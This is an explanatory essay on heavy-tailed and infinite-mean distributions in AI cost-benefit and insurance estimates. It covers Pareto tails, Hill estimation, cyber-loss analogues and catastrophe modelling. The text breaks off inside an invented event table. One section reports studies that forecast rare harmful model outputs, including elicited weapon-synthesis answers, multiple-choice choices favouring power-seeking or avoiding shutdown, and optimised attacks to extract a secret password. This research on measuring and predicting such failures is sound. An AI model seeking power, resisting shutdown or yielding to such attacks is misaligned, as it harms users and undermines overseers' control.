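# Infinite-Mean and Tail-Dominated Payoffs in Estimates of AI Risk and Benefit

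## When a distribution has no finite average

Cost-benefit analysis usually ranks options by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of $5 million, and an insurer covering a thousand such independent risks should pay out roughly $5 billion. For some quantities, the sum grows without limit as rarer and larger outcomes are included, so there is no finite average to rank options by. For others, an average exists, but most of it comes from outcomes too rare for anyone to have observed. Actuaries ran into both problems with catastrophe losses. Both now also arise in estimates of the possible harms and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), especially *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could change growth or survival on the scale of the industrial revolution or more.

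The oldest example is a coin game. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version in 1713. In the modern version, the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads, and pays the player $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected payoff is ½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no finite value. Yet every actual prize is finite, and the player wins $4 or less three times in four. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the paradox is that someone who maximises expected value should pay any finite fee for a single turn. Daniel Bernoulli replied in 1738 that extra money matters less to the rich, but Karl Menger later showed that bigger prizes bring the paradox back.

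An average can be infinite because of the distribution's *tail*, the part that holds the rare, extreme outcomes. In the St. Petersburg coin game, a prize twice as large is half as likely, so each size of prize adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. Many large losses roughly follow a similar power law, P(X exceeds x) ≈ c·x^(−α), where c is a constant and α is the *tail index*. A smaller α means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times rarer at α = 2 but only about six times rarer at α = 0.8. The St. Petersburg game has α = 1.

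The standard power-law model is the *Pareto distribution*, which has a minimum value θ and, above it, P(X exceeds x) = (θ/x)^α exactly. Its probability density is αθ^α·x^(−α−1), so its mean is

∫ x · αθ^α·x^(−α−1) dx = αθ^α ∫ x^(−α) dx, from θ to infinity.

For α above 1, the integral converges and the mean is αθ/(α−1). With θ = 1, the mean is 2 at α = 2, 6 at α = 1.2, and 101 at α = 1.01. For α at or below 1, the integral diverges. With θ = 1 and α = 0.8, for example, integrating up to a large value M gives 4·(M^0.2 − 1), which grows without limit because M^0.2 doubles each time M is multiplied by 32. At α = 1, the total grows more slowly, like the logarithm of M, but still without limit.

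Simple calculations can produce infinite means. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking 1/U. The chance that 1/U exceeds x is the chance that U falls below 1/x, which is 1/x, so 1/U is a Pareto variable with θ = 1 and α = 1, and its mean is infinite. The time to walk one kilometre at a speed drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 kilometre an hour has an infinite mean for the same reason. The reciprocal of a normally distributed number with mean zero has no finite mean either. Cost-benefit models often divide by uncertain quantities, and if such a quantity has a real chance of lying close to zero, the model's output can have an infinite mean without its builder noticing.

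### Four cases and the AI claims that fall under them

Chen and Wang define an *infinite-mean distribution* as one whose expected absolute value is infinite. This definition covers two of the four situations that people tend to conflate when arguing about AI.

A mean can be finite but come mostly from the tail. For example, the Pareto distribution with θ = 1 and α = 1.2 has a mean of 6, but about 88% of draws fall below it. The top 1% of draws supply 46% of the mean, and the top one in a million supply a tenth. Although the expected value exists, an estimate from a few hundred observations will probably be too low. An expected value like this is called a *tail-dominated estimate* when the outcomes that supply most of it are too rare to have been observed.

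Losses from AI incidents may well follow such a distribution. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that these losses could become heavy-tailed, with rare and severe events "dominating expected loss". They point to the growing size of the worst incidents, from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false claims in Google's AI search, which cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. This is some evidence that the tail is lengthening, but a handful of cases is too few to estimate a tail index reliably. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails, which can appear when an AI system shifts abruptly from one regime of behaviour to another. Perrier also cautions that knowing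 how a system's parameters vary is not enough to determine how catastrophic losses are distributed.

Incident losses could also have an infinite mean. Cyber risk is the closest analogue that has been measured. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, fitted a power law to more than 150 multi-victim cyber events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found that an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74. They measured size by number of victims, though, which translates only loosely into dollar losses.

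Explosive growth can give the gains from AI an infinite mean under simple assumptions. Suppose AI makes output grow at a rate g, and the boom has a constant chance λ of ending each year. The boom then outlasts t years with probability e^(−λt). A boom of length T multiplies output by e^(gT), so the chance that the multiple exceeds x is the chance that T exceeds (ln x)/g, which is x^(−λ/g). This is a Pareto distribution with tail index α = λ/g. If growth is 30% a year and the yearly chance of an end is 20%, α is about 0.67, which is below 1, so the expected multiple is infinite. The St. Petersburg game has the same structure, with the payoff doubling at every flip and an even chance of stopping. Real growth would presumably hit physical limits, but a spreadsheet with an uncertain end date and no such limit will contain this tail.

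When heavy-tailed gains and losses both have infinite means, their combined mean is undefined, because it would be infinity minus infinity. The mean is also undefined for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a tail index of 1 on both sides. The average of a million Cauchy draws is exactly as scattered as a single draw. Nover and Hájek's Pasadena game, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has alternating prizes and penalties, so its expected value is the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …. The terms add up to about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can halve the total or change it to any other number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out to value the range of claims that AI might bring anything from "cornucopia" to human extinction. Such claims raise this problem only if both the gains and the losses have tails heavy enough to give an infinite mean.

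The expected death toll from extinction is finite if we count only people now alive. There are about eight billion of them, so a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected toll of eight million deaths. The possible loss is enormous but bounded, so there is no tail index to estimate. The whole dispute is over the probability, and halving it halves the expected toll. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that reducing the risk of AI doom is worth paying for even if the risk is low, and that conclusion doesn't require an infinite mean. The mean could be infinite only if someone counted future generations, or the value of their lives, without any limit.

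Suppose a model gives AI's gains an infinite mean and treats extinction as a very large but finite loss. Its expected value is then plus infinity whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%, so the estimate doesn't change with the number that most people in the debate care about.

### The running example

The running example is an invented AI loss. Each year there is a 5% chance of an event, and its cost in billions of dollars follows a Pareto distribution with θ = 1 and α = 0.8. These figures do not come from data, although the tail index, α, is close to the one Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events.

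In most years no event occurs, so the median yearly loss is zero. The median event costs 2^(1/0.8) billion dollars, or about $2.4 billion. One event in 40 costs more than $100 billion, and one in 250 costs more than $1 trillion. The mean loss is infinite, both per event and per year.

The table gives simulated averages for this loss and for two Pareto distributions with finite means. The formula u^(−1/α) converts a uniform number u between 0 and 1 into a Pareto loss with θ = 1. Each simulation divides the range from 0 to 1 into as many equal slices as there are losses and uses the midpoint of each slice as u, so that random variation doesn't affect the comparison.

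| Number of simulated events | α = 2 (mean 2) | α = 1.2 (mean 6) | α = 0.8, running example (mean infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 59 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 109 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 196 |

*Average cost per event, in billions of dollars.*

At α = 2, the average has settled by the thousandth event. At α = 1.2, it approaches 6 but is still 7% short after a million events. In the running example, where α = 0.8, it grows without limit, and each tenfold increase in the sample eventually multiplies it by about 1.8. At 5% a year, a million events would take about 20 million years, so only the top rows matter to a real observer, and there the columns for 1.2 and 0.8 both show a slowly rising average.

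### Why a sample average proves nothing

Averaging normally relies on the *law of large numbers*, by which the average of independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean converges to that mean as the number of draws grows. Chen and Wang note that when the mean is infinite, the sample average goes to infinity instead. Any given sample still has a finite average, because it consists of finitely many finite numbers, so a finite average in the data is no evidence that the mean is finite.

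*Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (Gut and Martin-Löf, 2015) starts from William Feller's result that total winnings after n plays of the St. Petersburg game are close to n·log₂(n), with a probability that approaches one as n grows. The average per play is then about $10 after a thousand plays and $20 after a million, so a fair price per play depends on how many plays the parties have agreed on.

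Results from random runs are much less regular than those in the table above. EconPort, an economics teaching site, describes a computer simulation of the St. Petersburg game in which the average payoff was €2.1 after 10 repetitions, €4.5 after 250, €5.8 after 1,000 and €13.7 after 2,500. Someone who stopped at 1,000 might reasonably have thought the average was levelling off.

Monte Carlo simulation has the same problem. The analyst draws thousands of random scenarios from a model and reports their average result as an estimate of the expected value. In the running example, 10,000 scenarios give something like $59 billion per event, and a million give something like $196 billion. The estimate depends mostly on how many scenarios the analyst runs. Running more usually steadies a noisy estimate, but here it only makes the estimate larger, and the software raises no error.

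The share of the total that comes from the single largest observation is a better warning sign than the average. With a finite mean, this share shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. In the running example, the largest of the million simulated losses makes up 38% of the total, compared with 3% at α = 1.2 and less than a tenth of a percent at α = 2. Cirillo and Taleb ran this check on 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). The share did not fall towards zero however many epidemics they included, and they concluded that the plain sample average is meaningless for inference.

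### The objection that the world is finite

Real losses are bounded, because money and the number of people who can die are both finite. The largest simulated loss, about $75,000 trillion, is many times all the wealth that exists. Using a model with an infinite mean therefore needs justification.

Chen and Wang accept the premise but answer that infinite-mean models often fit the data better than the alternatives. Epidemics show how this can happen. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive (7.7 billion in 2020), so the mean death toll must be finite. But Cirillo and Taleb found that the data behave as though there were no limit, with a sample mean of 4.9 million deaths and a median of 76,000. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) had already explained that when the limit is far above anything yet observed, a tail that stops there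 is practically identical to one that goes on forever until very close to the limit, so no realistic sample can distinguish them. Cirillo and Taleb later included the limit in their calculation and estimated the mean toll of an epidemic at about 7 million, over 40% above the sample mean.

The running example behaves the same way. If every loss above $100 trillion is counted as exactly $100 trillion, the mean becomes finite, at $46 billion per event. The first three rows of the table do not change, because none of their simulated losses reaches that limit, and the third row represents 20,000 years of experience. Over any period that a decision-maker could care about, the bounded loss therefore behaves like the unbounded one.

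As *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes, nobody can be sure that a real dataset came from an infinite-mean model, and an analyst can always cut off or taper the tail. But how much this helps depends on knowing where to cut. Raising the ceiling in the running example from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion increases the mean from $46 billion to $75 billion, and no observation shows which ceiling is right. Doubt about whether there is a ceiling is even harder to deal with. Hájek and Smithson, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value as long as the player gives any probability above zero to the bank keeping its promise to pay the prizes. By the same arithmetic, an analyst who is 99% sure that AI losses have a ceiling, and gives the other 1% to the running example with no ceiling, gets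 an infinite expected loss.

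## Estimating the tail from past losses

The running example assumes a tail index α of 0.8. For real losses, an analyst has to estimate α, usually with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) describes insurance as one of the theory's prime applications, because the largest claims make up much of what an insurer pays.

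The result that matters most here is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. It concerns *excesses*, the amounts by which losses above a threshold u exceed it. As u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution* (GPD), and this holds for nearly every distribution that analysts use in practice:

P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ their shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β), and when ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. An analyst can use this formula to model the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution, much as a pollster can use the central limit theorem to model an average.

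The running example follows the formula exactly. The chance that a loss above u also exceeds u + y is (u/(u + y))^0.8, or (1 + y/u)^(−0.8), which is a GPD with ξ = 1.25 and β = 1.25u, so the scale grows in proportion to the threshold. Half of the losses above $10 billion also exceed $24 billion, and half of those above $1 trillion also exceed $2.4 trillion.

The theorem describes a limit that real data never reach, though. Albrecher and Beirlant note that a power law with a hard ceiling has ξ = −1 in the limit, however heavy its tail looks lower down. Occasionally the ceiling is low enough to be visible in the data. In their plot of annual German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, the top 15 data points bend away from the power law, and the fitted maximum is 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. More often the ceiling isn't visible, and someone who fits a GPD to thirty losses measures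 the shape of the tail over the range of those losses and assumes that it stays the same beyond them.

### Fitting a tail by hand

To fit a GPD, the analyst picks a threshold, keeps the k losses above it, and searches for the values of ξ and β that make the observed excesses y₁, …, yₖ most probable. This method, *maximum likelihood*, amounts to maximising

−k·ln β − (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/β).

Software can fit the tail almost instantly, but choosing the threshold where the tail begins is hard. If it is too low, everyday losses that don't follow a power law distort the fit, and if it is too high, few losses remain. *Pareto Models for Risk Management* warns that a distribution may be strictly Pareto only above a very large threshold. Chen and Wang's rule of thumb is to keep the largest 1% to 5% of losses, so an analyst who wants 25 tail losses needs a record of 500 to 2,500 losses.

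The *Hill estimator* is simpler, and a pocket calculator is enough for it. It assumes a pure power law above the threshold. The logarithms ln(X/u) of Pareto losses above u then follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α and variance 1/α², as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out. So the analyst averages the logarithms and takes the reciprocal:

α̂ = k / Σ ln(Xᵢ/u)

In the usual version, u is the largest of the losses left out.

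Suppose the six largest losses on record are $60, $18, $9, $6, $4 and $3 billion. With $3 billion as the threshold, the other five are 20, 6, 3, 2 and 1.33 times as large. The logarithms of these ratios are 3.00, 1.79, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.29. They add up to 6.87, so α̂ = 5/6.87 = 0.73, which implies an infinite mean.

A *Hill plot* shows how the estimate of α changes with the number of losses kept. For the same record, thresholds of $4, $6 and $9 billion give estimates of 0.74, 0.79 and 0.77. The analyst reads α off a stretch where the plot is roughly flat. In Chen and Wang's example, the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the plot is stable near the top 5% of losses, at about 0.85. Some plots have no flat stretch, and Chen and Wang mention one for AT&T's stock.

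Small gaps in the record can change the estimate substantially. Without the $60 billion loss, the estimate in the example rises from 0.73 to 1.03, which implies a finite mean. If the insurer had recorded that loss at a contract limit of $20 billion, the estimate would be 0.87. Such gaps are common, according to Albrecher and Beirlant. Some claims are reported late, others take decades to settle, and reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) may never learn the full size of a claim that exceeded their limit. Statistical methods can correct for claims known only to exceed some amount, but no method can recover an unreported loss.

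Analysts often check a GPD fit with a *mean-excess plot*, which shows the average excess over each threshold. If the GPD has a finite mean, the points should lie near a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). Chen and Wang warn that this check fails when the mean is infinite, because the true average excess is then infinite too. An analyst who still reads a slope s off the plot will compute ξ = s/(1 + s). For any positive s this is below 1, which implies a finite mean whatever the data. Chen and Wang point to a newer diagnostic by Bernhard Klar that does not require a finite mean.

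### How little the data decide

The uncertainty of the Hill estimate follows from the same logarithms, whose average over k losses has mean 1/α and standard deviation 1/(α√k), a relative error of 1/√k. Taking the reciprocal leaves the relative error about the same, so the standard error of α̂ is about α/√k. For an estimate of 0.85 from 25 losses, that is 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.18. The mean is only 6.6 times the smallest loss at the top of this interval, but infinite for any α below 1.

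Distinguishing an α of 0.9 from 1 takes about 300 tail losses, because the 95% margin of error, 1.96 × 0.9/√k for k losses, doesn't fall to 0.1 until k reaches 311. The running example's α of 0.8 is easier to distinguish from 1, but even with 62 events, only about half of all samples would exclude 1. At a 5% chance of an event each year, 62 events take 1,240 years on average.

One response is to stop trying to pin α down and average over its possible values, weighting each by how plausible it seems. But any weight on values at or below 1 makes the averaged mean infinite, just as any doubt about a ceiling does. Call that weight w. The mean is then

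w · (mean loss given α ≤ 1) + (1 − w) · (mean loss given α > 1).

The expected loss is infinite if the weight w on α ≤ 1 is above zero, because the mean loss in that case is infinite and losses are never negative, so the α > 1 term can't offset it. For example, an estimate of α = 2 from 25 losses has a standard error of 0.4. If the analyst treats the true α as normally distributed around 2 with that standard error, about 0.6% of the weight falls below 1, which makes the expected loss infinite even though α = 2 itself implies a finite mean.

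Ruling out α ≤ 1 in advance doesn't always help, either. Suppose the analyst spreads the weight evenly over values from 1 to 2. With θ = 1, the averaged mean is the integral of α/(α − 1) over that range, which diverges at 1. Whether the averaged mean is finite therefore depends on which values of α the analyst was willing to exclude beforehand, and no realistic number of losses can settle that. (Weitzman's dismal theorem, in the economics of climate change, is a Bayesian relative of this result.)

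A ceiling on losses removes the jump at α = 1 but leaves most of the uncertainty. With the earlier ceiling of $100 trillion, the mean cost per event falls smoothly through α = 1, from $46 billion at α = 0.8 to $23 billion at 0.9, $13 billion at 1 and $8 billion at 1.1. Over the whole interval from 0.52 to 1.18, it falls from about $520 billion to $6 billion. For a decision-maker who accepts some ceiling, the width of the interval matters much more than whether the estimate is above or below 1.

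### Measured tail indices

Chen and Wang collected estimates of α for earthquakes (Ibragimov and colleagues), wind (Rizzo), nuclear accidents (Hofert and Wüthrich), banks (Moscadelli), cyber losses (Eling and Wirfs; Eling and Schnell), IT projects (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) and innovation (Silverberg and Verspagen). The table adds marine claims from Albrecher and Beirlant, the cyber estimate by Henderson and colleagues, and two finite-mean results from *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025), with 95% intervals in brackets.

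| Losses or gains | Tail index α | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Wind catastrophe losses | about 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Wildfire suppression costs, Alberta | about 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
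| IT project cost overruns | can be 1 or less | Chen and Wang |
| Returns on some technological innovations | below 1 | Chen and Wang |
| Marine liability claims | 0.9 to 1.25 | Albrecher and Beirlant |
| Multi-victim cyber events, by number of victims | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Economic losses from climate extremes | 2.5 (1.5 to 5.9) | *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* |
| Deaths from climate extremes | 2.0 (1.1 to 5.9) | *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* |

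Infinite means are less common than the table suggests, because Chen and Wang were looking for examples of them. They also mention that the Swiss insurance regulator's default values for most major kinds of damage insurance lie between 1 and 2. The earthquake range comes from seismic theory, not from a record of losses.

Moscadelli's bank figures are probably the best-known case. He used data that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, had collected on *operational losses*, such as those from fraud and failed systems. Six of the eight business lines had an estimate below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly below it. The data hadn't excluded a finite mean for the other lines. Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova (2006) still took such estimates seriously enough to examine, in *Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational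 risk*, what infinite means would do to banks' risk models.

Most of the rows concern losses, but the row on innovation is relevant to AI's benefits. If the returns on some past technologies had a tail index below 1, an analyst can't assume that the gains from AI have a finite mean.

### Recent cyber estimates

Cyber losses are the losses in the table most similar to AI losses, and the newest estimates allow for a finite mean. Published exponents can be hard to compare, partly because of notation. A power law's density falls like x^(−α−1), so an exponent fitted to the density is one higher than the tail index α. For example, Henderson and colleagues published an exponent of 1.74, which corresponds to the tail index of 0.74 in the table.

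*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) fits an exponent of about 1.33 to losses from attacks on cryptocurrency protocols. The mean loss is finite if that exponent is the tail index α, but infinite if it is the density exponent, which would make α about 0.33. The paper also cites a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the power law, but in the goodness-of-fit test that Henderson and colleagues use, a p-value that small would be evidence against a power law.

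Henderson and colleagues also compared their power law with two distributions that have finite means, a lognormal and a power law with an exponential cut-off. Both fitted slightly better than the pure power law on average across 10,000 resamples of the data, but the differences were far from statistically significant. The authors kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would occur about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years across the resamples.

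Henderson and colleagues measure size by the number of victims, which gives another reason to doubt that the mean financial loss is infinite. They cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger. Suppose the total loss grows like the number of victims raised to some power b below 1. The loss then exceeds x when the number of victims exceeds x^(1/b), so a tail index of 0.74 for victims becomes 0.74/b for money. If b is 0.7, the index is 1.06 and the mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues regard cyber catastrophes as insurable. They estimate the loss from a 1-in-206-year event at up to $200 billion, and point out that two natural disasters in the last 20 years cost more than that.

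### What data exist on AI losses

To run the Hill estimator on AI losses, an insurer would need a dollar amount for each incident. Many incidents are on record, but few have dollar amounts. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which listed 1,498 incidents in June 2026. Each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. These 44,940 ratings only rank harms by severity. The Hill estimator needs ratios, and nobody knows how many times worse a "severe" harm is than a "moderate" one.

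*RiskNet* (2026) is far larger, with 54,386 incidents drawn from the news. It fits a power law, with an exponent of about 2.53, to the number of news reports per incident, so the fit describes the tail of press attention rather than losses. A chatbot's embarrassing remark can get more coverage than an expensive software failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose about AI risk, and codes the disclosures by the kind of harm, who would suffer it and whose AI is involved.

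When dollar figures exist, they tend to be totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that the FBI logged $893 million in AI-enabled fraud losses in the United States in 2025. That total could come from many small frauds or a few huge ones, and the tail index would be very different in the two cases.

Insurers' claims would be a better source, but so far there are few of them. AI rose from tenth to second place between 2025 and 2026 in the Allianz Risk Barometer, a yearly ranking of business risks, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* still described the loss situation as "relatively calm". This may be partly because insurers record some AI losses under older policies as ordinary cyber or liability claims. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was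 in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither price nor mention AI risk.

Trout and colleagues have slightly more evidence on frequency. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year, while their index of usage grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They caution that the data are noisy and that the incident index combines very different kinds of incident. The worst case can also grow while the rate falls, and they think this is happening.

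As of late 2026, there appears to be no published tail index for AI losses measured in money, so analysts borrow from other fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to price insurance for AI agents, uses documented losses from neighbouring fields, ranging from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar payment outages, but only to check that its assumed severities are plausible. It doesn't estimate how often AI agents cause claims. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) likewise draws on the heavy-tailed models that banks and insurers use for operational risk. Such borrowing may well be reasonable, but an analyst who takes an α of 0.7 from cyber insurance is assuming that AI losses resemble cyber losses, and the 95% interval from the cyber data doesn't include the uncertainty in that assumption.

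### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Unlike earthquake insurers, AI developers can run the system thousands of times before anyone relies on it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict failures too rare to appear in such tests.

Jones and colleagues' method relies on a language model's answers varying from one run to the next. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one try might get a harmful answer in one of a thousand tries. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*, p. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of how rare each one is. If the points lie near a straight line, extending the line predicts the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

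Suppose that the 1-in-100 prompt fails with probability e^(−16), about one in nine million, and the 1-in-1,000 prompt with probability e^(−8), about one in 3,000. Making the prompt ten times rarer halves the exponent. If this halving continues, the 1-in-10,000 prompt fails with probability e^(−4), or 2%, and the 1-in-100,000 prompt with probability e^(−2), or 14%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no failures.

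Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the errors were themselves rather heavy-tailed. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to the whole test set.

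In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative. These errors are small for a forecast made by fitting a line to ten points. However, as the authors acknowledge, multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

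Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when users behave differently from testers or when attackers adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how much the forecast depends on test prompts resembling deployment prompts. The forecast works only if the tail of the scores stays straight out to deployment scale and the test set contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one kind is too rare to appear in testing, the line describes only the other kinds.

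In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts contains 0.14 such attacks on average, and a deployment set of 891 contains about three. The forecast can't anticipate attacks that the test set lacks. On real user prompts marked as toxic, with no attacks added, the forecast was still too low for all eleven models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate forecasts for unseen queries using similar methods, but also finds that innocent rewordings can change a query's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

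Schwarzer and Niekum improve the forecast by changing the model itself, which an insurer cannot do with hurricanes. They trained models so that the scores of rare prompts fell closer to the line used for the forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, but they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on artificial tasks.

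### From frequency to harm

Even a perfect forecast of this kind is about how often a model misbehaves. A cost-benefit estimate needs the amount of damage too:

expected yearly loss = uses per year × chance of failure per use × mean loss per failure

Tests can give the chance of failure, but if the mean loss per failure is infinite, no reduction in that chance short of zero makes the expected loss finite. Suppose testing and repairs cut the yearly chance of the event in the running example from 5% to 0.05%. The chance of losing more than $100 billion in a year falls from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 80,000, which is surely worth paying for, but the expected loss is still infinite.

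Jones and colleagues' extrapolation is also easier than extrapolating damage would be, because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the maximum damage is unknown. An analyst could in principle fit the same kind of line to the logarithms of losses, which amounts to fitting a power law, but that would require loss data that AI lacks. Scale also matters more for damage. With α = 0.8, ten times as many failures typically make the largest loss about 18 times as large, since 10^(1/0.8) is about 18.

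### Losses from a moving target

The standard errors above assume that losses are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. AI strains both parts of this assumption.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault can cause losses at many businesses. Suppose 25 recorded losses came from five underlying faults, with losses of nearly the same size within each group. The record then holds about as much information as five independent losses, and the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.85 widens to between 0.10 and 1.60. Henderson and colleagues dealt with this problem in cyber insurance by counting all the claims from one cause as one event. This is the right approach, but it reduced more than 5,000 claims to a little over 150 events.

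Change over time is harder to handle. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can finish on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, agents at the end of a two-year claims record can handle tasks 64 times as long as agents at the start. The old data remain useful if losses get larger but α stays the same, because a mixture of Pareto distributions with the same α and different minimum losses still follows a power law with that α above the largest minimum.

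If α has fallen over time, an estimate from all past losses will be too high for current systems. For example, a record might contain 100 losses with the same minimum, 80 from older systems with α = 1.5 and 20 from the newest systems with α = 0.8. The expected average logarithm of loss divided by the minimum is 0.8/1.5 + 0.2/0.8 = 0.78, which gives a Hill estimate of about 1.28 and, by the usual formula, a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.53. An analyst would confidently rule out an infinite mean, even though losses from the systems now in use have one. If safeguards improve and the tail gets lighter, the estimate could instead be too low.

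Climate researchers can look for such changes. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* lets the tail index vary over time. Its estimates fluctuate around the estimate that assumes a constant index, and their intervals overlap heavily, so there is no clear trend. A generation of AI systems lasts months, and a similar check would need enough large losses from each generation to estimate its α separately.

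Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers can't rely on past losses alone and should use tests of each system as a substitute for some of the missing claims data. Albrecher and Beirlant note that reinsurers sometimes have to price a risk with no data, and that when data are scarce they combine records of related risks with expert opinion. This can work well. In Trout and colleagues' account, insurers of early nuclear plants expected one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. But the measured tail index for the size of nuclear accidents is 0.6 to 0.7, so even a good estimate of their frequency doesn't give a finite expected cost.

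## Building a loss curve from scenarios and models

The insurers of early nuclear plants had no past claims from which to estimate the tail of their losses. Hurricane and earthquake insurers have a milder version of this problem, because a century of records contains few of the largest events and the cities at risk have grown since. They rely on *catastrophe models*, which simulate possible events, including ones that have never happened, and add up the losses each would cause. Several groups have begun to build parts of such a model for AI.

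### From simulated events to an exceedance curve

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of simulated events, each with a yearly rate. For hurricanes, the catalogue may hold tens of thousands of storms. The model then calculates each event's intensity at each insured place, such as the wind speed at a particular house. Damage curves, which engineers have fitted to past claims, convert the intensity into a repair cost. Finally, the model applies the policy terms to find what the insurer would pay.

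The intensity of most AI events depends mainly on how many businesses they reach. Suppose a coding agent adds the same security flaw to many companies' software. If 10,000 businesses run the flawed software and each loses $800,000, the total loss is $8 billion. If a quarter of them have insurance that covers losses beyond the first $200,000, insurers pay 2,500 × $600,000, or $1.5 billion.

The table puts this event in a catalogue of six. All the figures are invented.

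| Event | Rate per 10,000 years | Businesses hit × cost each | Total cost | Yearly chance of this cost or more | Adds to mean yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update makes customer-service agents issue wrong refunds | 250 | 3,000 × $0.5m | $1.5bn | 1 in 20 | $38m |
| Leading model provider goes offline for three days | 150 | 30,000 × $0.1m | $3bn | 1 in 40 | $45m |
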